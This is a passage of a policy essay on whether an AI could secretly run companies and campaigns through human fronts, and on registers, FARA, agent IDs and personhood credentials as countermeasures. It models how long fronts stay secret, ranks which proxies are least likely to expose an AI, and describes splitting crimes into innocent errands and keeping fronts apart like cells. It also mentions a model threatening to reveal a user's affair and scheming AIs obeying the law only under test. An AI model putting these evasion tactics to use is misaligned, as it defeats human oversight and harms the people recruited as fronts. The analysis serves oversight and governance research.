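| Christina Chapman | That she was hiding where the workers were; by her account, not that North Korea was involved | $176,850 | Three years | An FBI investigation and a search of her home |
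| Staff at Andon Market | That they worked for an AI lab's shop, though not always who was interviewing them | Wages from Andon Labs | From April 2026 | Luna admitted it when asked, and the lab publicized it |
| Hannah Fry, whose name Cass used | That she had an agent, but she hadn't asked for the letter | Nothing | One letter | Her own team was running the experiment |

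## How much does having to act through people hold an AI back?

Most of the people known to have acted as fronts were cheap to hire, and several were discovered within a few years. Disclosure and signature rules hold a covert AI back if the risk of exposure matters more than the low price, but otherwise they mainly lead it to hire people.

### The argument that the rules constrain

1. Some acts, such as directing a British company or suing in an American federal court, need a human who signs or answers for them.
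2. That human is liable if something goes wrong.
3. A liable human may refuse, demand more money, face questions under oath or confess.
4. The more an AI does, the more of these humans it needs.
5. So a covert AI becomes slower, poorer and easier to expose as its reach grows.

Fewer acts need a human than the argument implies. Software can order goods by email, buy anything it can pay for upfront, and write letters for willing clients to send, all without the signature of anyone accountable for the result.

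Liability has gaps too. Krook (2026) concludes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that when an AI agent hires someone for an errand, that person's criminal liability depends on what they know. In law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime is an *innocent agent*. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.

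Krook imagines an AI that splits the preparations for a terrorist attack into five errands: buying fertilizer, buying a backpack, renting storage, finding out where a big sporting event will be, and buying tickets to it. Each errand is legal, so someone who does only one of them has no crime to confess. In the apple case, the blame passed to the man with the poison, but if an AI without a human operator hands out the errands, there is no such person to blame.

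Debts are less forgiving than criminal law, since someone who signs a lease in her own name owes the rent whatever she knew.

A refusal does little to hold an AI back if someone else will agree. *RentAHuman*, a website where AI agents can hire people, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The paper argues that attackers who needed someone to act in person used to recruit slowly, through dark-web forums, encrypted chats or personal contacts, and that a marketplace software can search removes most of that delay. It compares such marketplaces to services that pay people to solve the puzzles that keep bots off websites. But signing up for errands is a much smaller step than agreeing to be a company's director.

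A front's demand for more money is a better argument that the AI is held back. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, stress that an AI needs resources whatever its goal, because it cannot run without money for computing. Paying a front £20,000 instead of £450 therefore leaves the AI with less of the money it needs.

A front can also steal the money. A company's sole director can usually empty its bank account, and an AI can't sue her because it isn't a legal person. Human criminals have a similar problem and often solve it with threats. An AI might do the same, and Krook cites an experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a user's affair. But threats give people a reason to go to the police.

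An AI doesn't necessarily need many more people as its reach grows. Some nominee directors stood in for as many as 4,000 companies each, so an AI could expand a long way with a handful of fronts if it accepted that reusing them would leave a trail. The most solid part of the argument seems to me to be that the AI must choose between many people who might talk and a few who are easy to trace.

### The argument that the rules create demand for fronts

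1. The duties bind people and companies, so an AI can't be punished for breaking them.
2. They fall away once a person carries the message.
3. That person need not know that an AI is behind it.
4. So the rules mainly give an AI a reason to hire people.

The duties don't bind the AI. Arbel and colleagues think liability for humans alone will fall short because a competent agent that can advance its goals by doing harm will sometimes do so without telling any human. The threat of a fine affects such an agent only indirectly, when it leads a provider to change the agent's design, an owner to watch it more closely, or a front to ask for more money.

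When an AI acts through a person, the EU's chatbot notice doesn't apply, because it covers only direct interaction with an AI. California's bot law largely doesn't apply either. Signature rules do, because they place duties on the person who signs. A lawyer who signs an AI's brief has to make a reasonable inquiry into it, and a director who signs an AI's contract owes the company her own judgement. They may neglect these duties, but they still have them.

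Helpers who don't know what they are involved in are safer in one respect, because they can't reveal it, but they also have no reason to keep quiet about their work. A freelancer who thinks her job is ordinary will happily tell a bank clerk or her sister about the employer who never turns on his camera. If she starts to suspect something and decides not to ask, her ignorance may no longer protect her legally. Krook notes that a "don't ask questions" approach can count as *wilful ignorance*, which courts may treat much like knowledge.

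Even if every step of the argument held, demand for human fronts would not show that the rules fail to constrain an AI. Hiring someone takes money and time, and it creates a witness. American employers' identity checks are the reason North Korean programmers needed Christina Chapman's help, and also the reason the evidence was in her house. The stronger complaint is that the recruit who needs £450 carries the legal risk, while the AI loses a replaceable helper.

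The two arguments therefore differ less over how the rules work than over how much a human front costs, how likely one is to expose the AI, and how many the AI needs.

### Can an owner say that the AI did it?

Having a responsible person on paper would do little if an owner could escape liability by saying that an AI had acted alone. In civil lawsuits, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

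The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the excuse that an AI acted on its own. Its example of a failed attempt is the Air Canada case, in which the airline also called its chatbot a "separate legal entity." Courts would therefore likely have rejected the excuse even without the law.

Plaintiffs also still have to prove every element of their case. The committee pointed this out in reply to TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. The enacted text expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability.

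Suppose the food-labelling consultancy's AI agent gives a cheese maker bad advice, and he has to recall a batch and sues the firm. Under AB 316, the founder can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but he can argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The cheese maker would answer that the founder hadn't read the agent's messages for a year. The law makes that neglect harder to excuse, so it gives owners a reason to keep watching their agents.

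It is less clear whether AB 316 covers the freelancer who sent the advice. She arguably "used" the AI if she knew she was pasting its words, but it would be odd to say so if she thought they came from her employer. If an AI with no owner runs on a rented server, AB 316 applies to nobody, except perhaps the company that developed the model.

The law firm Pillsbury reports that a federal executive order from December 2025 tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct innovation. The order mentions rules on algorithmic discrimination. A rule about courtroom defences seems a less likely target.

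### Which proxies are likely to talk?

Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of proxy betrays the person or AI using it, so the last column is a judgement.

| Proxy | What they know | Legal exposure | How they might expose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone whose name the AI borrows | Nothing | Almost none, as a victim | Very likely to deny involvement if anyone asks, but knows nothing more |
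| Unwitting signer | The task, but not who wants it | Little under criminal law; possibly debts | Unlikely to report anything until something looks odd, then likely to hand over every message |
| Front who believes in a human client | That they are hiding someone | Debts, bans, fines or prison, depending on the scheme | Has a reason to keep quiet until the police call, and may then name a client who doesn't exist |
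| Front who knows the client is an AI | Enough to identify it as an AI | The same, with less room to plead ignorance | Has the most to tell, and the most to offer in exchange for a lighter sentence |
| Lawyer or other licensed professional | Varies | Sanctions, and perhaps the end of a career | Likely to ask questions or refuse at the start |

An AI's best choice of front seems to be someone who believes the client is human. She has a reason to keep the client secret, and if she told anyone, she would say she was working for a person.

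Criminal liability generally rises with knowledge, so the AI and its helper both benefit if the helper knows less. The people they deal with may also prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to avoid checking whom they deal with, because checks cost money and a business that never looked is harder to blame.

Krook's count of outcomes makes the liability gap look bigger than it is. He considers four parties (the user, the AI, its developer and the hired person) in five scenarios, for 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, where a user sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on facts such as knowledge or negligence, and in nine the party isn't liable. Five of those nine outcomes are the AI's, and it can't be liable in any scenario. In all five scenarios, the hired person's liability depends on what they knew.

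When nobody can identify the user, the hired person may be the only human the police can find. Krook thinks this would give the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible. It would also give her a strong incentive to cooperate, and her messages might show whether the AI had departed from its user's instructions.

### How long would the secret last?

A simple model gives some idea of how risk grows with the number of fronts. Suppose each front has the same chance *q* of exposure in a year, and that one exposure doesn't affect another. A front stays secret for a year with probability 1 − *q*. For *n* fronts to stay secret for *T* years, that has to happen *nT* times, so the probability is

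(1 − *q*)^(*nT*)

If *q*, the chance that a front is exposed in a given year, is 2%, a single front stays secret for five years with probability 0.98^5, or about 90%. The probability that twenty fronts all stay secret that long is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

The best-known estimate of a comparable rate comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would involve too many people to stay secret. He used three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half.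 From these he calculated the yearly chance that any one person leaks as 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI.

Twenty fronts would have a 99.96% chance of staying secret for five years at the lowest of these rates, and still about a 98% chance at the highest.

But Grimes meant his figures as lower bounds, to make the conspiracies look as durable as possible. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. For the FBI he counted 500 people, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If I put 28 into his formula, the leak rate rises from 0.02% to about 0.44% a year, and the twenty fronts' chance of staying secret falls to about 65%.

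Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection to the head counts and adds others that point the opposite way. Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, and nobody knows how many succeeded. A leak also doesn't always lead to exposure. Others had described the NSA's activities before Edward Snowden, but Snowden brought documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before the press took it up. Hagen, who thinks people dismiss conspiracy theories too quickly, concludes that such a calculation may not be feasible.

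Even a correct leak rate for government employees would fit paid fronts badly, because an employee with a career and a pension has reasons to stay loyal that a stranger recruited on Facebook lacks. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, which is how most of the known fronts were exposed. As far as the record shows, none of the fronts came forward first.

I applied Grimes's method to the fronts themselves and got very different estimates of the annual chance of exposure per person. Chapman worked for three years before the authorities stopped her, which implies about 21%. The 28 nominee directors in the leaked files had worked for perhaps ten years each, which implies about 0.25%. Both figures are rough, and they are probably too high because they come from people who were found.

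| Yearly chance of exposure per front | Where it comes from | One front secret for 5 years | Twenty fronts secret for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | Grimes, lowest | Over 99.99% | 99.96% |
| 0.02% | Grimes, highest | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 28 nominee directors | 99% | 78% |
| 0.44% | FBI case, counting 28 analysts | 98% | 65% |
| 2% | Illustration | 90% | 13% |
| 21% | Chapman | 31% | Practically zero |

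I estimate the rate at between 0.25% and a few percent a year for fronts in lawful-looking businesses, and well above that for fronts in active fraud, because fraud victims complain. An AI whose companies paid their bills would attract less attention than any of the schemes in the record.

Replacing fronts doesn't remove the risk, because people who leave still know what they did. Grimes first published a formula in which the chance that a conspiracy had been exposed could fall as conspirators died, but his *Correction* (2016) showed that this chance can only rise over time. The results for a constant number of people didn't change. If an AI keeps twenty posts filled and replaces everyone each year, a hundred people could talk by the fifth year. Suppose each person has a 2% chance per year of exposing the scheme, and former fronts are as likely to do so as current ones. The chance of keeping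 it secret for five years is then about 0.2%, compared with 13% if the same twenty people stay.

### One exposure or many

The model treats exposures as independent, but they wouldn't be. Twenty fronts might be paid from the same account or have contracts with the same odd wording. If they could only be exposed all at once, by an event with a 2% chance each year, the secret would have a 90% chance of lasting five years, the same as for one front. So at the same rate per front, connections between fronts make it more likely that none is exposed, but a failure then exposes them all. News of one arrest could also frighten the others into talking.

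An AI could keep its fronts apart, as terrorist groups do with cells. Krook imagines a team of AI agents organized this way, in which each branch may know only its own task. But each front then needs its own accounts, story and employer, which takes more money and care.

Exposing a front may not expose the AI. If the police question the consultancy's freelance director and she tells them everything she knows, they learn about a busy man abroad who emails her instructions. They may reasonably conclude that he is an ordinary fraudster who got away. If only one exposed front in ten leads investigators to the AI, the AI's chance of staying hidden behind twenty fronts for five years rises from 13% to about 82%.

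When a front is exposed, the AI would still lose the front's company and whatever was in its bank account. If each of its twenty fronts has a 2% chance of exposure a year, the AI should expect to lose about two in five years. The 13% chance that none is exposed in that time matters only if a single exposure would ruin the whole operation.

Investigators have other leads. Krook points out that a court can order a company to preserve chat logs, so an AI that runs on the company's servers may leave a record there. But an AI running on its own copy of an open model has no account for anyone to search.

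### What the rules would slow down

The rules would most hinder an AI that needed many public acts quickly. Suppose the consultancy's agent wanted companies in twenty countries by the end of the year, each with a local director and a bank account, and planned to sue competitors in several of them. It could write all the papers in an afternoon, but it would then have to wait for twenty people to answer advertisements, pass identity checks and visit banks, and for lawyers to decide whether to accept the client. Running more copies of itself wouldn't shorten the wait.

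Public acts also raise the rate of exposure, which the model holds constant. A director who signs one filing a year may never be asked about it, but in a lawsuit the other side's lawyers can question her under oath, and buying land in Germany puts her in front of a notary.

An AI needs much less secrecy for a plan that is over before anyone investigates than for a lasting business. If each of twenty fronts had a 2% chance per year of giving the secret away, all twenty would keep it for a month about 97% of the time. For a plan that short, the delay in recruiting people may matter more than the chance that they talk.

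These rules would barely hinder an AI with only a few covert aims. To rent servers through an ordinary company, it would need only one inattentive owner, or one front to sign a lease and an annual filing. If the arrangement with the front had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years, and paying the rent on time would improve those odds. This is worrying because the scenarios that writers on AI risk describe often begin with a few people giving the AI a safe place to run.

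Whether an act is public or quiet doesn't always determine how hard it is. For example, the air-quality agency in Los Angeles received more than 20,000 emails before a vote, and no law required anyone to sign them.

### Would an AI need to hide at all?

Both arguments assume that the AI has something to gain by hiding. A third position is that the rules matter little because people will follow AI advice openly and lawfully, as when a shopkeeper lets a chatbot set prices.

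*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push people into handing control to AI. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. The same pressure applies to governments and cultural life. Humans could lose their influence this way without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers giving way to AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority", but because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage.

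Both works are forecasts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people already hand over decisions. It used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, apparently sent them almost word for word, and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

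Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could badly distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat rarely shows what the user did next. Still, moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated those conversations more favorably than average. The increase may partly reflect who chose to give feedback. The cases also mostly involved private matters, and a person who lets Claude write to a girlfriend might be more careful with a company's money.

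A board that knows it is following an AI's advice can compare that advice with another model's, or stop asking. An AI that wants something the board would refuse therefore has a reason to hide its involvement, though it may only need to hide its aim. It can truthfully disclose that it is an AI, recommend a supplier and get a director's valid signature without revealing why it prefers that supplier.

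Signature rules at least keep a person in place who has the right to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think societies have served human interests partly because they needed human work and judgement, and a director who signs contracts without reading them supplies neither. She could start reading them again, but this would get harder the longer she waited if, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts, people who depend on AI lose the skills they would need to take over.

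## Could the law reach whoever stands behind the signer?

A director can sign whatever an AI sends her, so her signature doesn't prove that she made the decision. Governments already have some tools for identifying who is behind a signer, because human criminals use fronts too. Several countries keep registers of companies' real owners, and the United States requires people who do political work for foreign clients to disclose it. Researchers have proposed technical tools as well, such as identifiers for AI agents and credentials that prove a user is human.

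### America's vanishing register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, when few states required companies to disclose their real owners. The Treasury's original rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 2022), required companies to report "the individuals who actually own or control an entity" to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit. The law firm Dorsey (2022) quotes the definition of a beneficial owner as any individual who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it, directly or indirectly. The control test could cover someone who secretly ran a company without owning shares.

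The rule could not cover an AI, because an AI isn't an individual. The Treasury also didn't expect ordinary outside advisers to count as controllers. According to Money Laundering Watch's *Second Post in a Two-Post Series on the CTA Implementing Regulations*, the department reasoned that a company's officers remain responsible for decisions they base on outside advice. An AI's instructions would look like such advice, and the officer who followed them would be the controller. The rule excused a nominee from the list only if she was acting for another individual. A nominee acting for an AI would therefore have had to report herself, and her report would have been correct.

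Companies began reporting their owners in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies and owners. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), and said it would delete what Americans had already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a victory for small businesses and said it did not compromise national security. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

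Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. The exemption remains in force in the meantime. The full register lasted little more than a year, so investigators had hardly any time to show whether it exposed hidden owners.

If the food-labelling consultancy's AI agent had set up its Delaware company in 2024, the company would have reported the founder, who owns the parent firm, but the entry would not have shown that he had stopped reading the agent's messages. Today the company would report nothing.

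A bank would still make its own checks before opening an account. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, American banks had to identify each individual who owned 25% or more of a company and one individual who managed it. The founder would be named in both roles. Banks can also see a company's payments, which a register doesn't record. Indian banks flagged money mules partly because cash moved through their accounts unusually fast. But a consultancy that receives fees and pays a laboratory, a freelancer and a hosting company looks like any other consultancy.

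### Britain's identity checks

Britain kept its register and made it stricter. Companies must tell the registry, Companies House, about each *person with significant control*. That person must be "an individual" who meets at least one of five conditions in *References to people with significant control over a company* (2023), a schedule to the Companies Act. The first three are holding more than 25% of the shares, holding more than 25% of the votes, and being able to appoint or remove most of the board. The fourth covers anyone else who has, or uses, "significant influence or control", and the fifth covers control through a trust or firm.

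The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) gives examples of the fourth condition. One is a person outside the board who regularly directs a significant part of the board. Another is a founder with few shares left whose voting recommendations the shareholders almost always follow. An AI that ran a company through its director would fit the first example if it were a person. Professional advisers and suppliers don't normally count, though they can if their role goes well beyond the usual one.

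In the example, the agent hired a freelancer to direct a British company. The right entry depends on who holds the shares.

| Who holds the shares | Whom the company should name | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's firm | The founder | That he no longer supervises anything |
| The freelancer, who thinks she holds them for a busy man abroad | The freelancer, because the man doesn't exist | That someone else gives the orders |
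| The freelancer, who knows that her client is an AI | The freelancer | That an AI gives the orders |

British law treats shares that one person holds for another as belonging to the other person. In the middle case, the freelancer would therefore be giving false information by naming herself if the busy man were real. Because he does not exist, her entry is probably accurate, even though she believes it is false. If she named him instead, he would have 14 days to verify his identity and would fail.

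Identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025, and existing directors and controllers had a year to comply. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that in the first year about 90% of live companies complied, the registry verified more than 12 million appointments, and the checks led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts the exact share of compliant companies on 11 November at 88.1%, with another 11.4% on the way to compliance or enforcement.

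None of these figures is a count of hidden controllers. The check confirms a director's identity, but Companies House still has to take her word for who runs the company.

The checks may have increased the demand for fronts, as Tax Policy Associates predicted. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*, published as the checks began, quotes the fraud expert Graham Barrow telling The Times that there had "already been a significant increase" in British people paid to front companies controlled from abroad. He put the price at £500, close to the £450 that a Facebook recruiter offered in 2023. If demand did jump, enough people seem to have been willing to keep the price down, but Barrow gave no count, and two prices are weak evidence.

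Enforcement has so far mainly targeted people who skip the identity check. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) found that Companies House sent 983,000 warning letters between November 2025 and May 2026, and that 183,000 controlling shareholders were then in default. The registry can impose a fine of up to £2,000. The Insolvency Service won its first three convictions in September (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). Two directors had signed accounts without verifying themselves, and a third had let one of them carry on. Their fines ranged from £80 to £307, before costs, and nobody accused them of fronting for anyone.

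Honest people can complete the checks online for free, but the checks have gaps. The government has not set a date for checking companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that are controlling shareholders. People find such gaps quickly. Britain has a separate register of the overseas entities that own British property, and ACAMS's *New UK Property Ownership Register Displays Early Signs of Weakness* describes 27 filings that named another offshore entity, or a trustee company, as the real owner.

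Tax Policy Associates wants to target the fronts themselves. It would have new directors type out a statement that they understand the penalties for acting on someone else's behalf without declaring it, and it wants well-publicized prosecutions of people who do so. A reader replied that someone they knew with a learning disability seemed to be caught up in such a scheme and needed protection. Since some fronts may be vulnerable in this way, the typed statement is probably the better idea. It might also prompt an honest freelancer to ask her employer to turn on his camera.

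### Making people name their client

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938, requires anyone who does political or advocacy work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, reveal whom they work for, and report on the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026), the law prohibits no activity, so a registered lobbyist can say whatever she likes for a foreign government.

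Enforcement has come in bursts. Caplin & Drysdale, a law firm, counts 19 criminal cases against 61 people and organizations around the Second World War, with 36 convictions. The law was rarely enforced in the years before 2016, when an official report criticized the Justice Department's handling of it (Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*). Prosecutions then increased, but in February 2025 the Attorney General told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage. She also disbanded an FBI task force whose work had led to some of the cases.

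The results since then are mixed. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), the musician Pras Michel received 14 years in prison in November 2025 for his part in an unregistered lobbying campaign. Jurors deadlocked in the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update* lists the conviction of David Rivera, a former congressman. FARA.us also reports that the Justice Department deferred its prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of working for South Korean intelligence.

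Registration did not expose these people, because their offence was failing to register. Investigators had to find the foreign client some other way. FARA gave them a charge they could bring without proving that the lobbying did any harm.

The law doesn't cover work for an AI, since a foreign principal must be a government, a party, a person or an organization. It might still affect the freelancer. If she lobbied a federal agency over the labelling rule on behalf of the busy man abroad, he would count as a person outside the United States, and she might have to register and name him. An official who tried to contact him could then discover that he didn't exist, which a British or American company register wouldn't reveal. She might instead qualify for an exemption for commercial work, and Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026)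 reports that the Justice Department plans to broaden the exemptions corporations commonly use.

A legislature could copy FARA and require people to declare that they are acting on an AI's instructions, but it would be hard to decide whom the law should cover. FARA is already broad. In October 2024, the Justice Department told an American nonprofit to register because it planned to hold a conference with a foreign organization and pay for policymakers and journalists to attend. An AI version might cover millions of people, including a woman who sends a complaint about a landfill after a chatbot improved it. Limiting the law to people who take *direction* from an AI would help, but direction and advice can produce the same letter. An unwitting signer couldn't comply, because she wouldn't know she had anything to declare.

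### Identifiers for AI agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his co-authors propose labelling the software itself. Each running instance of an AI, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. They think IDs are most warranted when an AI makes payments or contacts people. A related proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), would link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

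If this worked, it would reveal far more about the consultancy than a company register could. The laboratory could look up the agent that ordered its tests and find the founder's firm. If the same identifier appeared in the website's chat, the freelancer's morning instructions and the drafts of a dozen clients' comments, an investigator could see that one agent had produced all of them.

But an ID helps only if the agent carries it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service dealing only with agents can refuse any without an ID, but that this is harder when the service has other users who don't have IDs. A laboratory that takes orders from humans by email can't tell an agent without an ID from a human customer. IDs can also be stolen.

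Standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST proposed a project on identifying and authorizing AI agents, aimed mainly at companies that run agents on their own systems. Such controls would help a founder who wanted to supervise his agent but would do little about an agent that nobody supervises. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would be practical at scale.

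Designers are still working out how to identify AI agents and hold their owners accountable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that an agent can generate cryptographically without a central authority. It points out that a fingerprint of the model's weights isn't enough, because every agent using the same release has the same fingerprint. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for every AI identity to have a human owner who is accountable "in substance, not merely form". The consultancy's founder has stopped reading, so he is an owner only in form, and no cryptographic scheme can detect this.

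### Proof that a user is human

Even if an AI drops its own ID, it can't easily get proof of being human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) bases its proposal on this. A person enrols once with an issuer, which checks that they are a real person and gives them a digital credential. When a website requires proof, the person's device uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the website needs to check, that they haven't already used it there, but not their name.

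If the agency in the Los Angeles air-quality case had accepted only one comment per credential, a campaign that wanted to send 20,000 comments would have needed 20,000 people to take part. Such credentials would also help the anonymous critic whom Lamo and Calo worried about in their objection to bot-disclosure laws, who could prove they were human without giving up their anonymity.

The privacy objection is mostly about enrolment, since the cryptography hides what people do with their credentials. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such credentials, describes existing systems that recognize people by their irises or by three-dimensional scans of their faces. Spain's data-protection authority ordered one such project, Worldcoin, to stop collecting biometric data in March 2024. An issuer could also refuse people or make mistakes, and someone without a credential might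 lose access to much of the internet if enough websites required one.

A credential also doesn't stop its holder from lending it. The freelancer could enrol, prove that she is human and paste in whatever the agent sends her, or she could hand over her phone. Requiring a face scan at each use would make lending the phone harder, but she could complete the scan and then follow the agent's instructions. She would still meet the credential's requirement, which is that a human is present.

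The privacy protection makes lenders harder to catch. Researchers found the British Facebook recruits because one woman's name appeared on so many companies, and a credential that carries no name from one website to the next removes that trail. Usage limits have the opposite effect, because if each credential is good for only one account per website, the AI needs another person, and so another possible witness, for every extra account there.

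### Duties on the AI itself

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, starts from the problem that the other tools all depend on a human who knows what is going on. It argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when a user orders them to break it, as a decent employee would. It also suggests that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Since nobody can fine or imprison an agent, the duties would take effect mainly through how developers train and test agents, and through rules about which agents governments and companies may use.

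A law-following agent at the consultancy would not have typed the founder's name on a tax declaration under penalty of perjury, or put a real cheese maker's name on a comment without asking him. But it could still have hired the freelancer. The EU requires no notice if she reads and approves each email, and in most places it is legal to work for an employer one has never met. An agent that obeys every law can therefore exercise a good deal of covert authority unless legislators forbid it directly.

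The approach is also weakest against the AIs that most need restraining, because a scheming AI could obey the law during tests and break it afterwards. Even without scheming, current models usually conceal that they are AIs when a prompt tells them to.

### Would open recognition help?

Backers of Delaware's and Argentina's plans say a legal form keeps AI-run companies visible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if America offers no lawful form for such businesses, they will move offshore and onto "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". A recognized company gives a victim something to sue. According to The Next Web, Javier Milei says regulators would have a named structure to deal with instead of software operating out of sight.

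The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that taking accountable humans out of a company's decisions creates a gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the company built on Jayakarta's site. His example is a good answer to the argument from visibility, because everyone knew who ran the Dutch East India Company and that did not restrain it.

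Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, says that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The law professor Ann Lipton has narrower doubts, about Delaware's liability shield. If she is right, operators have less reason to choose the new entity over an ordinary company.

Whether recognition would reduce the demand for fronts depends on why operators want them. Some would willingly admit that an AI runs the business and name a human only because the law requires it. Andon Labs, whose AI manages a shop in San Francisco, signed the lease because the AI couldn't. Recognition could spare such operators some formalities, though both proposals keep a role for people.

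An operator with something to hide, or an AI hiding on its own behalf, would still prefer an ordinary company with a £500 director to the scrutiny that comes with Delaware's form.

Recognition could still help indirectly if it came with a duty to register. Honest AI-run businesses would then move into the new form, and an ordinary company that an AI secretly ran would be breaking a rule. Delaware's plan is a voluntary trial, so it creates no duty to register. Argentina's draft would require automated companies to declare themselves, but an operator could avoid this by not describing its company as automated.

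Governments could also record AI control without giving AI any new legal standing, which would avoid Suleyman's objection. Companies House or the American tax authority could add a question to its forms asking whether an automated system makes the company's main decisions without human review. The freelancer's entry is accurate now, but if she knew about the AI, she could no longer truthfully complete the form without disclosing it. An inattentive founder would at least have to answer a question about what his agent does. The agent could fill in the form for him and tick "no", as it could with his tax declaration, but investigators would then have a false statement to start from.
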